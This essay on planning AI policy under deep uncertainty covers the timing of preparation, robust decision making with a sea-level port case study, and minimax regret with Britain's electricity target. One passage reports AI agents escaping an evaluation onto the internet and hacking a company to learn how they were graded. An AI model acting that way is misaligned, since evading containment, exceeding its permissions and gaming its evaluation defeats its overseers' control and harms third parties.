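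Action against misuse of present models needs to start earliest, because the models already exist. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, several banks, United Airlines and America's air traffic system within about two weeks. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) links the failures to a growing number of AI-equipped attackers, years of neglected maintenance and hurried software fixes that cause failures of their own. In *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, finding no cyberattack, no common cause and apparently no role for AI. If he is right, the outages are not evidence of misuse, but they still show that the systems are fragile. Those systems will take years to repair, and attackers could exploit them with current models.

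The claim that ordinary policy can handle everything else also looks weak. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even wide use of existing AI would change work and culture. The report lacks such a scenario partly because the Centre wanted its scenarios to be thought-provoking. But in Plateau, the hacking wave requires no further breakthrough after the one that produces the open model, and governments pass laws only after the damage is done.

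### Which tasks cannot wait for better AI

Even if transformative AI is coming, some of the preparation for it can wait. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the strongest version of this idea in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). On this view, everyone should work only on keeping superintelligence under control, because other preparations will not matter if it turns against people, and if it stays under control, it can solve the remaining problems better than people could.

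MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some tasks. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to develop expertise in it. They give four main reasons why other tasks cannot wait:

- Some dangers come before the help does. A small group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country, and would then control any later system that might have restored the balance.
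- Precedents last. They expected major agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has stood for nearly 60 years.
- Treaties, new institutions and training take years, and superintelligence might not speed them up much.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

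These are good reasons for starting particular tasks early, and the last applies to few scenarios besides transformative AI. But much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend is capacity building, such as making sure that civil servants in sensitive posts can use the best AI models and that agencies pay enough to attract technical experts. They write that much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. That is true of capacity building, but much less true of their suggestions for slowing AI down, which they say would probably need international agreement to work.

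The best date to prepare for also depends on the task. In Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage, MacAskill and Taylor find that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years. They find that work to improve the future in other ways has the most leverage if automation takes longer, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from that work.

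They estimate that a future without takeover would be roughly 30–50% better with automation in 2035 than in 2027. To get this, they multiply the chances of four things: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. Taylor's figures are 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21, for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.27, for 2035. By the same method, automation in 2035 is 55–90% better than in 2045, largely because both expect authoritarian countries, especially China, to have more influence by 2045. Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, and correcting this would reduce Taylor's estimate of how much better 2035 is than 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Since Taylor calls many of these inputs "illegible guesses", the distinction between tasks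 is more useful than the percentages.

Scenarios in which AI arrives late can also require early action. MacAskill and Taylor's examples include building a community of AI safety researchers in China and supporting politicians now seeking junior offices. Both take many years and are useful mainly if AI arrives late. A government that gave extra weight to early arrival could neglect such work because it is slow.

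Delaney's advice to plan around the 30th percentile has the same problem. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance by about 2031 and a median of 2038, which puts the 30th percentile around 2033. A nine-year project begun now would miss that date but still have roughly a 60% chance of finishing in time. A single planning date is convenient for setting a work programme, but planners should not use it to decide which projects to drop.

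Delaney's reasoning also implies that people with different beliefs should focus on different dates. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect it mainly if AI arrives unusually soon, so the typical disaster might fall around the 20th percentile of their forecast for AI's arrival. If they think catastrophe is nearly certain, they should focus on later dates, when survival is more plausible. Delaney adds that people in AI companies and key government posts should concentrate on very early dates and school pupils on later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

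### When the same scenario calls for opposite measures

A government that knows transformative AI needs early action still has to decide which action to take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will need many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

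Others disagree about how to enforce restraint. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack those projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead. Even Forethought's 2025 paper includes both a measure to slow the period of fastest progress through regulation and one to speed up algorithmic research now, so that the transition starts earlier and spreads over more years.

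Giving transformative AI extra weight cannot settle these disputes. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance, and China is as likely to honour a pause as to break it. A pause reduces the loss by 40 if China honours it and increases the loss by 30 if China breaks it. The expected benefit of a pause is then 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 30 = 1, so pausing is slightly better than not pausing. Tripling the weight of transformative AI raises the benefit to 3. But if the chance that China complies is 40%, the total is −0.4, and tripling makes it −1.2. The decision depends on China's likely behaviour, so a planner would do better to study that than to argue about how much extra weight to use.

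### Resilience or restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against measures aimed at superintelligence. They argue that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet, and that some protections against superintelligence would do harm in that future. Licensing powerful models or banning open ones might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market in a few companies, so that one flaw in a popular model could affect everything built on it. Conversely, open models strengthen ordinary defences but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

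They therefore recommend starting with measures that help in either future, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government. For now, they would also cautiously promote open models and competition, while staying ready to change course. They reject assigning probabilities to AI catastrophe because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model. Their approach still involves a judgement about likelihood, because anyone who promotes open models "for now" is assuming that a dangerous superintelligence is not close enough to outweigh the benefits.

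Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which could be controlled because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models are a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions can delay access only that long, they say, governments should focus on securing hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also admit that these resilience measures require more of governments than restrictions do, since many agencies must fund and coordinate them, and that the American government does this badly. Resilience therefore also takes a long time to build.

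They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) shares much of their economic outlook but not their view of the dangers. By their account, Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. He doesn't specify the restrictions, so they are hard to score against scenarios. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes almost the reverse argument, which suggests that people with opposite views of AI can support the same measures. It rejects the comparison with earlier technologies but says the two may be right about policy, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

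Events have since changed part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now call for urgent action on cyberattacks, for legal liability for companies whose agents cause harm, and for more investment in ways of controlling agents.

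They still believe that danger will grow gradually enough for society to respond, and they cite the incident as support, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from able to do serious harm. Their case for resilience depends heavily on this belief, since a society cannot recover from permanently losing control of its AI systems the way a hospital can recover from a cyberattack. Gradual growth helps only if the warnings come early enough. If control methods take two years to develop and adopt, and agents go from a first public incident to causing serious harm in one, a government that waits for that incident before acting will have those methods a year too late.

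## Robust decision making: finding the probability at which early action pays

Kapoor and Narayanan distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophe. Planners in other fields who distrust their own probabilities start with a measure, find the futures in which it would be worthwhile, and only then ask whether those futures are likely enough to justify it. The best-known method of this kind is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in a 2003 book. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

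A robust option does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. It need not be the best in any of them. In the invented example, building capacity is second best in both scenarios, which makes it a natural candidate.

### The five steps

1. **Frame the decision.** Officials and analysts agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors that matter, and a model of how options and factors together produce results.
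2. **Run the options through many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. A computer works out how each option does in hundreds or thousands of them.
3. **Find the conditions in which an option fails.** Analysts search the results for a short description of the futures in which the option misses its goals.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** Officials see what they would gain and lose by switching options, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be to make switching worthwhile.
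5. **Revise the option.** They might add a cheap early step, or a later step that depends on a warning sign, and then test the new version in the same way.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2020) describes an early application of robust decision making by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Robalino and Lempert modeled many energy users who learn from one another about new technologies. They ran the model with 1,611 different sets of assumptions, picked out the five factors that mattered most, and scored each policy by its regret. The combination of tax and subsidy did better when climate damage was at least moderate and the market for new technology differed from the textbook model in certain ways, for example when costs fell as more people adopted a technology. The last step of the method is to search the remaining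 assumptions for futures that would overturn the result.

Someone who expects little climate damage and an efficient market can accept this analysis and still prefer the tax alone. Both they and their opponents can now see which beliefs that preference depends on.

### Scenario discovery

The third step, finding what the failures have in common, is hard to do by eye with five uncertain factors and 500 futures. Sometimes a single threshold explains the failures, as in the planning for the Thames barrier, but often they depend on a combination of factors.

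Scenario discovery uses a computer search to find such combinations. One common algorithm starts with the full range of every factor and repeatedly trims thin slices from the edges, keeping the part where the cases of interest are most concentrated. The result is a set of simple conditions, such as "the terminal lasts more than 50 years". The futures that meet all the conditions make up the scenario.

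Coverage and density measure how good the scenario is. Coverage is the share of all cases of interest that fall inside the scenario, so low coverage means it misses many of the futures that officials should worry about. Density is the share of futures inside the scenario that are cases of interest, so low density means many false alarms. Loosening the scenario's conditions usually raises coverage and lowers density, because it lets in more cases of interest but also more of the other futures.

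The organisers in Ottawa and Brussels chose their scenarios first and then asked what governments should do. Scenario discovery starts with the decision and builds scenarios only from futures that would affect it.

### Should a port prepare for extreme sea-level rise?

Each of the Port of Los Angeles's 20 container terminals needs a major upgrade every few decades. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) worked with the port's technical staff on whether to harden a terminal against extreme sea-level rise at its next upgrade, which they assumed would be in 2020. Hardening would add 1% to the cost of the upgrade but would cost much more at any other time, so the port would consider it only during an upgrade.

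The terminals look safe today. Their edges stand about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and the high-voltage cables under the floor run at 2.8 metres. In about a century of records, the sea has never risen more than roughly 1.5 metres above its usual level. But if the ice sheets lost ice rapidly, floods could eventually become so frequent that the port would have to rebuild a terminal early and write off its remaining value.

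Suppose the terminal would otherwise last L years, and flooding becomes intolerable τ years after the upgrade. As a share of the upgrade's cost, hardening saves:

(L − τ)/L × e^(−0.05τ) − 0.01

The first factor is the part of the terminal's life that flooding would cut off. The second factor discounts a future loss at 5% a year, and the last term is the price of hardening. If flooding never becomes intolerable within the terminal's life, hardening loses the 1% it cost.

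For example, if a terminal would last 80 years and flooding becomes intolerable after 40, hardening avoids a loss worth 6.8% of the upgrade today, for a net saving of 5.8%. If flooding becomes intolerable after 60 years, the net saving is only 0.2%. If the terminal would last only 70 years and flooding becomes intolerable after 60, hardening loses 0.3%.

Sriver and colleagues treated ordinary sea-level rise, from warming water and small glaciers, as well understood, and described it with probabilities based on past observations. They treated five other factors as deeply uncertain: how fast rapid ice loss would raise the sea, when it would start, how much tides and storms would vary, how long the terminal would last, and how much flooding the port would tolerate. They sampled 500 combinations of these factors, spread across the plausible ranges. For each combination, they averaged the savings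 over 700 equally likely versions of ordinary sea-level rise.

Hardening paid in 173 futures and failed in 327. In a few it saved up to 20 times its cost. Scenario discovery then found three conditions that best predicted when it would pay:

| Factor | Range sampled | Condition | Evidence that it will hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sea-level rise from rapid ice loss | 0–30 mm a year, starting between 2010 and 2100 | At least 14 mm a year if it starts in 2010, plus 0.3 mm for each year it starts later | 14–16% likely |
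| Lifetime of the terminal | 30–100 years | More than 50 years | Longer than any the port has experienced |
| Spread of hourly sea levels around the yearly average, on a statistical scale | 517–569 mm (now 517) | More than 533 mm | At the high end of the evidence; some studies expect no change |

The first condition combines a date and a speed, because the later rapid ice loss starts, the faster the sea must rise to do the same damage. Rapid loss starting in 2040 would have to add at least 23 mm a year to sea level. If it started after about 2063, even the fastest rise in the sample would not be enough. The amount of flooding the port would tolerate hardly mattered, so its managers didn't need to settle on a limit.

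Of the 500 futures, 113 met all three conditions, and hardening was worthwhile in 109 of those, so the scenario's density is 109/113, or 96%. Hardening was also worthwhile in 64 futures outside the scenario, so the scenario's coverage is 109/173, or 63%.

### From the scenario to a probability threshold

How likely would this scenario have to be for the port to harden the terminal? Let P be its probability, S₁ the average saving in futures that meet the conditions, and S₂ the average saving in all the others, which is negative. Hardening breaks even when:

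P × S₁ + (1 − P) × S₂ = 0

Solving for P gives −S₂ / (S₁ − S₂), which Sriver and colleagues put at 7%. This threshold is like the 5.7% and 52.4% in the invented example, but it comes from 500 futures instead of two. It implies that hardening saves about 13 times (93/7) as much on average inside the scenario as it loses outside. If the average loss outside were 0.5% of the upgrade's cost, the average saving inside would be about 6.6%.

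The true threshold is probably higher, because Sriver and colleagues gave every sampled future in the scenario the same weight, including the few with very large savings. If those few futures are less likely than the rest, the average saving is smaller and the scenario has to be more likely to justify the expense.

They turned to the evidence on probability only at this point. The first condition implies a sea-level rise of about two metres by 2100, which is near the top of published projections. They estimated the condition's probability at 14% using an assessment based on how fast glaciers can physically move, and at 16% using one based on California's official guidance. The estimates are close even though the two assessments differ in their upper limits and in how they spread the probability.

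At first sight, this seems to settle the matter in favour of hardening, since 14% is twice the threshold. But hardening generally pays only if the other two conditions hold as well. If the three are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(ice loss) × P(long lifetime) × P(larger variation) ≥ 7%

With ice loss at about 15%, the other two probabilities must multiply to at least 47%. If they are equal, each must be about 67% or more. If the port were certain that the terminal would last more than 50 years, the chance of larger variation would still have to be between 44% and 50%. Sriver and colleagues saw little support for figures this high and concluded that the port might reasonably choose not to harden this terminal, even if hardening cost only 1% as much as the upgrade. A wider analysis of four of the port's facilities found one where hardening might be warranted.

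They also checked the result with an ordinary probabilistic analysis, which gives every factor a best-estimate probability distribution from the start, and it led to the same advice. The chance that hardening would pay was below 1% unless the terminal lasted more than about 50 years, and at most 16% even if it lasted 100. Hardening paid in 35% of the 500 sampled futures, but the sample was meant to explore what could happen, including unlikely futures, so the 35% is not a probability. An official who mistook it for one would have thought hardening was an excellent investment.

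Both methods gave the same advice, so the port study does not show that robust decision making leads to better choices. The method's advantage here is that a critic can see that the decision depends on ice loss, storms and the terminal's lifetime, and can dispute any of the three. Sriver and colleagues consider the ordinary analysis more streamlined when people trust the probabilities.

### Why a cheap measure can still fail

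The port study casts doubt on the claim that governments should prepare for an extreme scenario because preparation is cheap and the potential loss is large. Hardening was cheap, and on average it saved 13 times as much in the scenario as it lost outside it. It still did not pay, because too many things had to go wrong together before it helped.

AI measures often depend on several conditions too. Suppose a licensing system for large AI developers has a probability threshold of 10%, and is worthwhile only if transformative AI arrives within five years, only a few companies can build it, and those companies obey the rules. Ord's estimate for the first condition is about 20%. To reach the threshold, the probabilities of the other two must multiply to at least 50%, or about 71% each if they are equal. A minister who compared the 20% with the 10% threshold would approve the system too easily.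 Tripling the weight of early arrival would make this mistake worse, because the minister would still not have examined the other two conditions.

Two differences tend to make the threshold for early action lower for AI than for the port, though planners still need to calculate it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss 40 years away counts for 14% of its size, while a loss ten years away counts for 61%. Many AI measures, such as hiring expert staff, also have benefits in other scenarios, whereas a hardened terminal has no use if the sea stays low.

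The port study also leaves out some choices. Sriver and colleagues assumed that if flooding became too frequent, the port would have to carry out a complete early upgrade. If it could do something cheaper instead, hardening now would be worth even less. Governments, too, often have more options later than a simple model includes, although some AI measures might no longer be possible by then.

### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

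Robust decision making can produce a threshold that officials compare with the evidence, as in Los Angeles. But its developers also recommend a decision rule called robust satisficing, which is to choose the option that performs acceptably in the widest range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad, philosophers writing for the Global Priorities Institute, ask whether this rule is rational.

Mogensen and Thorstad see the rule's appeal. An option that looks best on someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out, and ignoring those seems unwise. But the rule has little practical record to support it, because the methods are fairly new and the policies they inform may take decades to succeed or fail. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore judge the rule mainly on the reasoning behind it.

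Their most serious worry is that the rule implicitly assigns probabilities. An analyst has to count futures to say that one option does well in more of them than another, and a simple count gives each future equal weight. Because exactly one of the futures will happen, this is hard to distinguish from treating them all as equally likely. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta openly accepted this in an early account of robustness in 1972, noting that their measure gives the same result as assuming equal probabilities and scoring each outcome 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not.

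In the port study, the number of futures in which hardening pays depends partly on the range of lifetimes the analysts chose to sample. Sriver and colleagues spread lifetimes evenly from 30 to 100 years, so about 71% of them exceeded 50 years. If they had sampled only lifetimes from 30 to 60 years, a third would have exceeded 50, and hardening the same port would have paid in fewer of the 500 futures.

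One possible reply is to count probability distributions instead of futures. An option would then be robust if its expected result is acceptable under most of the distributions that the evidence allows. This avoids the objection only if no single distribution is the correct one. If one is, giving them equal weight treats each as equally likely to be true, which averages them into a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid when analysts count futures directly, but they are unsure whether counting distributions avoids it, partly because advocates of the method often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

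This objection is much more damaging to a rule that counts futures than to Sriver and colleagues' reasoning. They based their advice on comparing a threshold with separate evidence, not on the fact that hardening failed in 327 of 500 futures. Equal weights did affect the threshold, but they said so and explained which way it would move.

Robust satisficing also requires someone to decide what counts as acceptable, and the answer can reverse the choice. Take the losses in the invented example:

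- If a loss of up to 50 is acceptable, building capacity and early specific action both pass in both scenarios.
- If the limit is 40, only early specific action passes in both.
- If the limit is 20, early specific action fails in both, while waiting and building capacity each pass in one.

A minister who wants early action could get it by choosing a limit that favours it, without mentioning probability. Officials should set the limit before they see the results, and explain their choice.

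Mogensen and Thorstad find one good argument for counting how often each option is "good enough" rather than how often it comes first. They compare the probability distributions to voters. Suppose 60% of voters favour a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If officials offer two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax wins with 40% against 30% and 30%. If voters can approve every option they find acceptable, both versions can keep the full 60%. Licensing could lose to waiting in the same way if an AI plan lists six versions of licensing and one of waiting.

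The argument works only if the standard for approval is fixed. The 2003 RAND book measures performance by regret, so that leaders can make choices that will not look foolish later compared with the available alternatives. But adding an option can change the regret of the others, and therefore which of them pass. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes, because a disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable is still a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. They add that other voting methods, which need no standard of acceptability, might work better still, but they leave the question open.

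### Attempts to apply the method to AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full method to AI policy quantitatively, with a model, many sampled futures, scenario discovery and a probability threshold. RAND lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience as the areas where it uses the method. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a more general case for this family of methods in a period of rapid change. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions, and recommends using several models, learning over time, and working out robust solutions with the people affected.

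The closest attempt is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026). They ask what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, such as cut off computing power or contact foreign governments. They listed 65 such capabilities and 28 crisis scenarios, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type of crisis, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination.

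For each capability in each scenario, they judged whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects. So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and they consider the results tentative.

A government could improvise only one of those 13 capabilities during a crisis. The rest would need preparation, which supports acting early. Two capabilities, mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the outcome decisively. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. The pilot therefore gives some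 tentative support to starting with capacity building, but it also suggests that coordination alone would rarely stop a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

Mengesha and colleagues leave their scenarios unweighted, because adding probabilities would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. They admit this is not neutral, since the mix of scenarios then acts as a set of weights. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the most severe one, and most of their scenarios resemble a world of rapid AI progress. Similarly, 12 of the 15 national scenarios once used in American emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government thought it needed.

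The pilot also doesn't include what each capability would cost, and by design it doesn't indicate when to invest. It therefore can't show how likely a crisis must be before preparation is worth the money, which is the figure a finance ministry would ask for.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of robustness without the modelling. They recommend building capacity whatever one believes about when AGI will arrive, and they separate this from policies that make sense only on a particular timetable. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, depend on AGI arriving early, while waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it arriving later. They want officials to state these assumptions openly.

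Sarma and colleagues also consider the claim that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much, and warn that, taken to extremes, it could justify almost any spending on precautions. Yet they use a version of it when they say security policy should assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would cost much more than building testing facilities too soon. They may well be right, since such facilities have many uses and the chance of early arrival is not small. But the port's 13-to-1 ratio was not enough to justify hardening, so an argument from unequal costs also needs a probability.

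Other recent RAND work addresses related questions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. This is close in spirit to robustness. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is mathematical, but it uses game theory to work out how rivals in a race are likely to respond to one another.

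A full study is not possible because no one has an accepted formula for how much harm a licensing system or a pause would prevent. For the port analysis, Sriver and colleagues knew roughly what hardening would cost and could write a formula for the loss it would prevent. Computing power is not an obstacle, since their analysis needed only a simple spreadsheet and a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

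A ministry could still try a rough version by treating the choice of model as another uncertain factor. It might ask several groups that disagree about AI to estimate what a licensing system would achieve, run each group's estimates through the same futures, and calculate a threshold for each. If the thresholds ran from 5% to 12%, and all the groups put the scenario's probability above 20%, they could support licensing without agreeing on why it works. If the thresholds ran from 2% to 60%, evidence about whether licensing works would help much more than better forecasts of when AI will arrive.

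## Minimax regret: choosing without probabilities, and what that hides

In the invented example, probability thresholds don't settle the choice if credible estimates for transformative AI run from 3% to 60%. Minimax regret settles it without using probabilities. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). British energy planners, who call it least worst regret, use it to decide how much generating capacity the country should pay for. *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2023) applies it to climate policy.

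As a formula, the regret from option a in scenario s is:

regret(a, s) = loss(a, s) − smallest loss available in s

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Maximin skips the subtraction and picks the option with the best worst outcome.

In the example, the smallest loss available is 30 if transformative AI arrives (T) and 0 if progress stays ordinary (O).

| Option | Regret in T | Regret in O | Largest regret | Worst loss |
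|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| Early specific action | 0 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

Minimax regret leads to building capacity, while maximin leads to early specific action. A minister who wanted to avoid arguing about probabilities would still have to decide which rule to use.

### Why planners usually prefer regret to maximin

Under maximin, a scenario can determine the choice even if the choice hardly affects what happens in it. Suppose officials add a war scenario in which the country loses 199 if the government has waited on AI, and 200 if it has spent money on either of the other options. Maximin now picks waiting, because its worst loss is 199 rather than 200. Minimax regret still picks building capacity, because the regrets in the war are only 0, 1 and 1.

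Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each loss from between 0 and 1. Maximin, which they call minimax cost, gave an average loss of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected loss would average 0.325. Minimax regret therefore did almost as well without knowing the probabilities, although equally likely scenarios favour a rule that ignores likelihood.

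Public bodies have another reason to like minimax regret. Infrastructure decisions can be worth a lot to particular firms, and Anderson and Zachary note that a fixed procedure without subjective probabilities helps officials avoid any suggestion of favouritism.

The problems with minimax regret arise because the planner considers only each option's largest regret, not because of the subtraction. If a planner instead weights regrets by probability, the options rank the same as they would by expected loss, because the subtraction lowers every option's expected loss by the same amount. At a 10% probability of T, that amount is 3.

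### How an option nobody picks can change the choice

Suppose officials add a crash programme, in which the government takes over the largest AI laboratories. Its loss is only 5 in T but 60 in O. This lowers the smallest loss available in T from 30 to 5, so every other option's regret in T rises by 25. The second column of figures below shows the result, and the third adds a further scenario, discussed later.

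| Option | Largest regret, original example | With the crash programme | With the backfire scenario too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 95 | 95 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| Early specific action | 25 | 25 | 80 |
| Crash programme | not listed | 60 | 90 |
| **Choice** | **Build capacity** | **Early specific action** | **Build capacity** |

The government doesn't pick the crash programme, but listing it switches the choice from building capacity to specific action. Specific action has the lowest expected loss of the four options only if the probability of T is between 52.4% and 58.3%. The officials have therefore led the government to act as if transformative AI were more likely than not, without any new evidence about AI.

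Someone who wanted the government to wait could use the same trick. Suppose an industry group proposes a deregulation package that would gain society 70 in O and lose 110 in T. If officials add it to the original three options, the largest regrets are 70 for waiting, 73 for building capacity, 95 for specific action and 80 for the package, so the rule picks waiting. But with the package available, waiting never has the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability of T. If the claimed gain is real, the package is best whenever T is less than about 55% likely. If the claim is false, the package should not be on the list. Either way, the government has no reason to prefer waiting to building capacity.

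Anderson and Zachary prove that this is a general problem. If an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitably chosen losses. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because an option's worst loss doesn't depend on the alternatives.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Kvekvetsia (2024) gives an example with three investments, in which the largest regret is 8 for the second and 7 for the third, so the rule picks the third. If the running cost of the first investment falls from 14 to 11, the third's largest regret rises to 10 while the second's stays at 8, and the rule switches to the second. The first is a poor choice either way, with a largest regret of at least 40. The third has the lowest expected cost both before and after the change.

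The answer can also depend on whether officials consider measures separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which loses 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and 4 in the other if it doesn't. Considered alone, each project should go ahead, because 3 is less than 4. When the projects are considered together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both, and 4 for doing one. If two ministries each ran this calculation for their own AI measure, both would proceed, but a cabinet that ran it for the pair would approve only one.

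Defenders can reply that caring about regret means accepting dependence on the list of options, since people judge a decision against what they could have done instead. Jörg Stoye has set out eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, so the rule is at least consistent. But Anderson and Zachary also show that any regret-based rule that is unaffected by changes in unchosen options, and meets some mild technical conditions, amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who uses regrets must therefore either accept probabilities or let unchosen options influence the decision.

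### How an unlikely scenario can change the choice

A critic might then add a scenario in which early measures backfire, for example because licensing gives one company the whole market and its systems then fail. The losses are 0 for waiting, 5 for building capacity, 80 for specific action and 90 for the crash programme. The regrets equal the losses because the smallest loss is 0. Minimax regret now selects building capacity again, as the last column of the table shows. Maximin also switches to building capacity, because the worst loss from specific action rises from 30 to 80.

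In an expected-loss calculation, the critic would need some evidence that the backfire scenario could happen. If T has a 55% chance, specific action has an expected loss 1.1 lower than building capacity. The backfire scenario would need about a 2% chance, taken from O's share, to reverse that ranking. Under minimax regret, the scenario reverses the choice even if its chance is one in a million.

The most extreme case Anderson and Zachary construct has three possible projects and five scenarios, and the rule rejects all three projects. Removing any one scenario changes the advice, and each removal leads to a different set of projects.

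### How two minor scenarios set Britain's electricity target

In 2015 National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, had to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It used five main scenarios and 14 variants, and calculated the cost of each possible amount of capacity as:

cost = £17,000 × expected shortfall in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × megawatts of capacity

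An extra megawatt is worth its price if the country would otherwise expect to run short for at least 2.9 hours that winter (49,000/17,000).

*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) shows that two scenarios determine the answer to problems like this. As capacity grows, the shortfall shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, while the cost of capacity rises steadily. Total cost and regret in each scenario are therefore both convex, or bowl-shaped, curves. If only one scenario had the largest regret at the recommended capacity, the planner could reduce that regret by buying a little more or a little less. Two regret curves must therefore cross at the recommended capacity, one from a scenario in which the country has bought too much and one from a scenario in which it has bought too little. The other scenarios have no effect unless they become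 more extreme than these two.

Both decisive scenarios were minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter. Their regret curves cross at 47.8 gigawatts (GW). National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it had to choose an amount that matched one of its scenarios. It had excluded a scenario the government wrote to keep its advice independent, but including that scenario would not have changed the recommendation.

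The same 47.8 GW would minimise expected cost if the low-demand variant had a probability of 0.68, the cold-winter variant 0.32 and the other 17 scenarios zero. Few planners would defend those probabilities, but in this case they made little difference to the answer. When Zachary gave equal probabilities to the five main scenarios, or to all 19, with or without the government's scenario, the answers ranged from 47.7 to 48.1 GW. They are this close because the regret curves have nearly the same shape and the scenarios are fairly evenly spaced between the extremes.

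AI scenarios are less well behaved, and Zachary's formulas suggest what would happen with more distant extremes. Suppose there are only two scenarios, and at any level of protection the severe one causes r times as much expected harm as the mild one. If protection reduces harm exponentially and costs a fixed amount per unit, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the severe scenario's probability as:

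1/ln(r) − 1/(r − 1)

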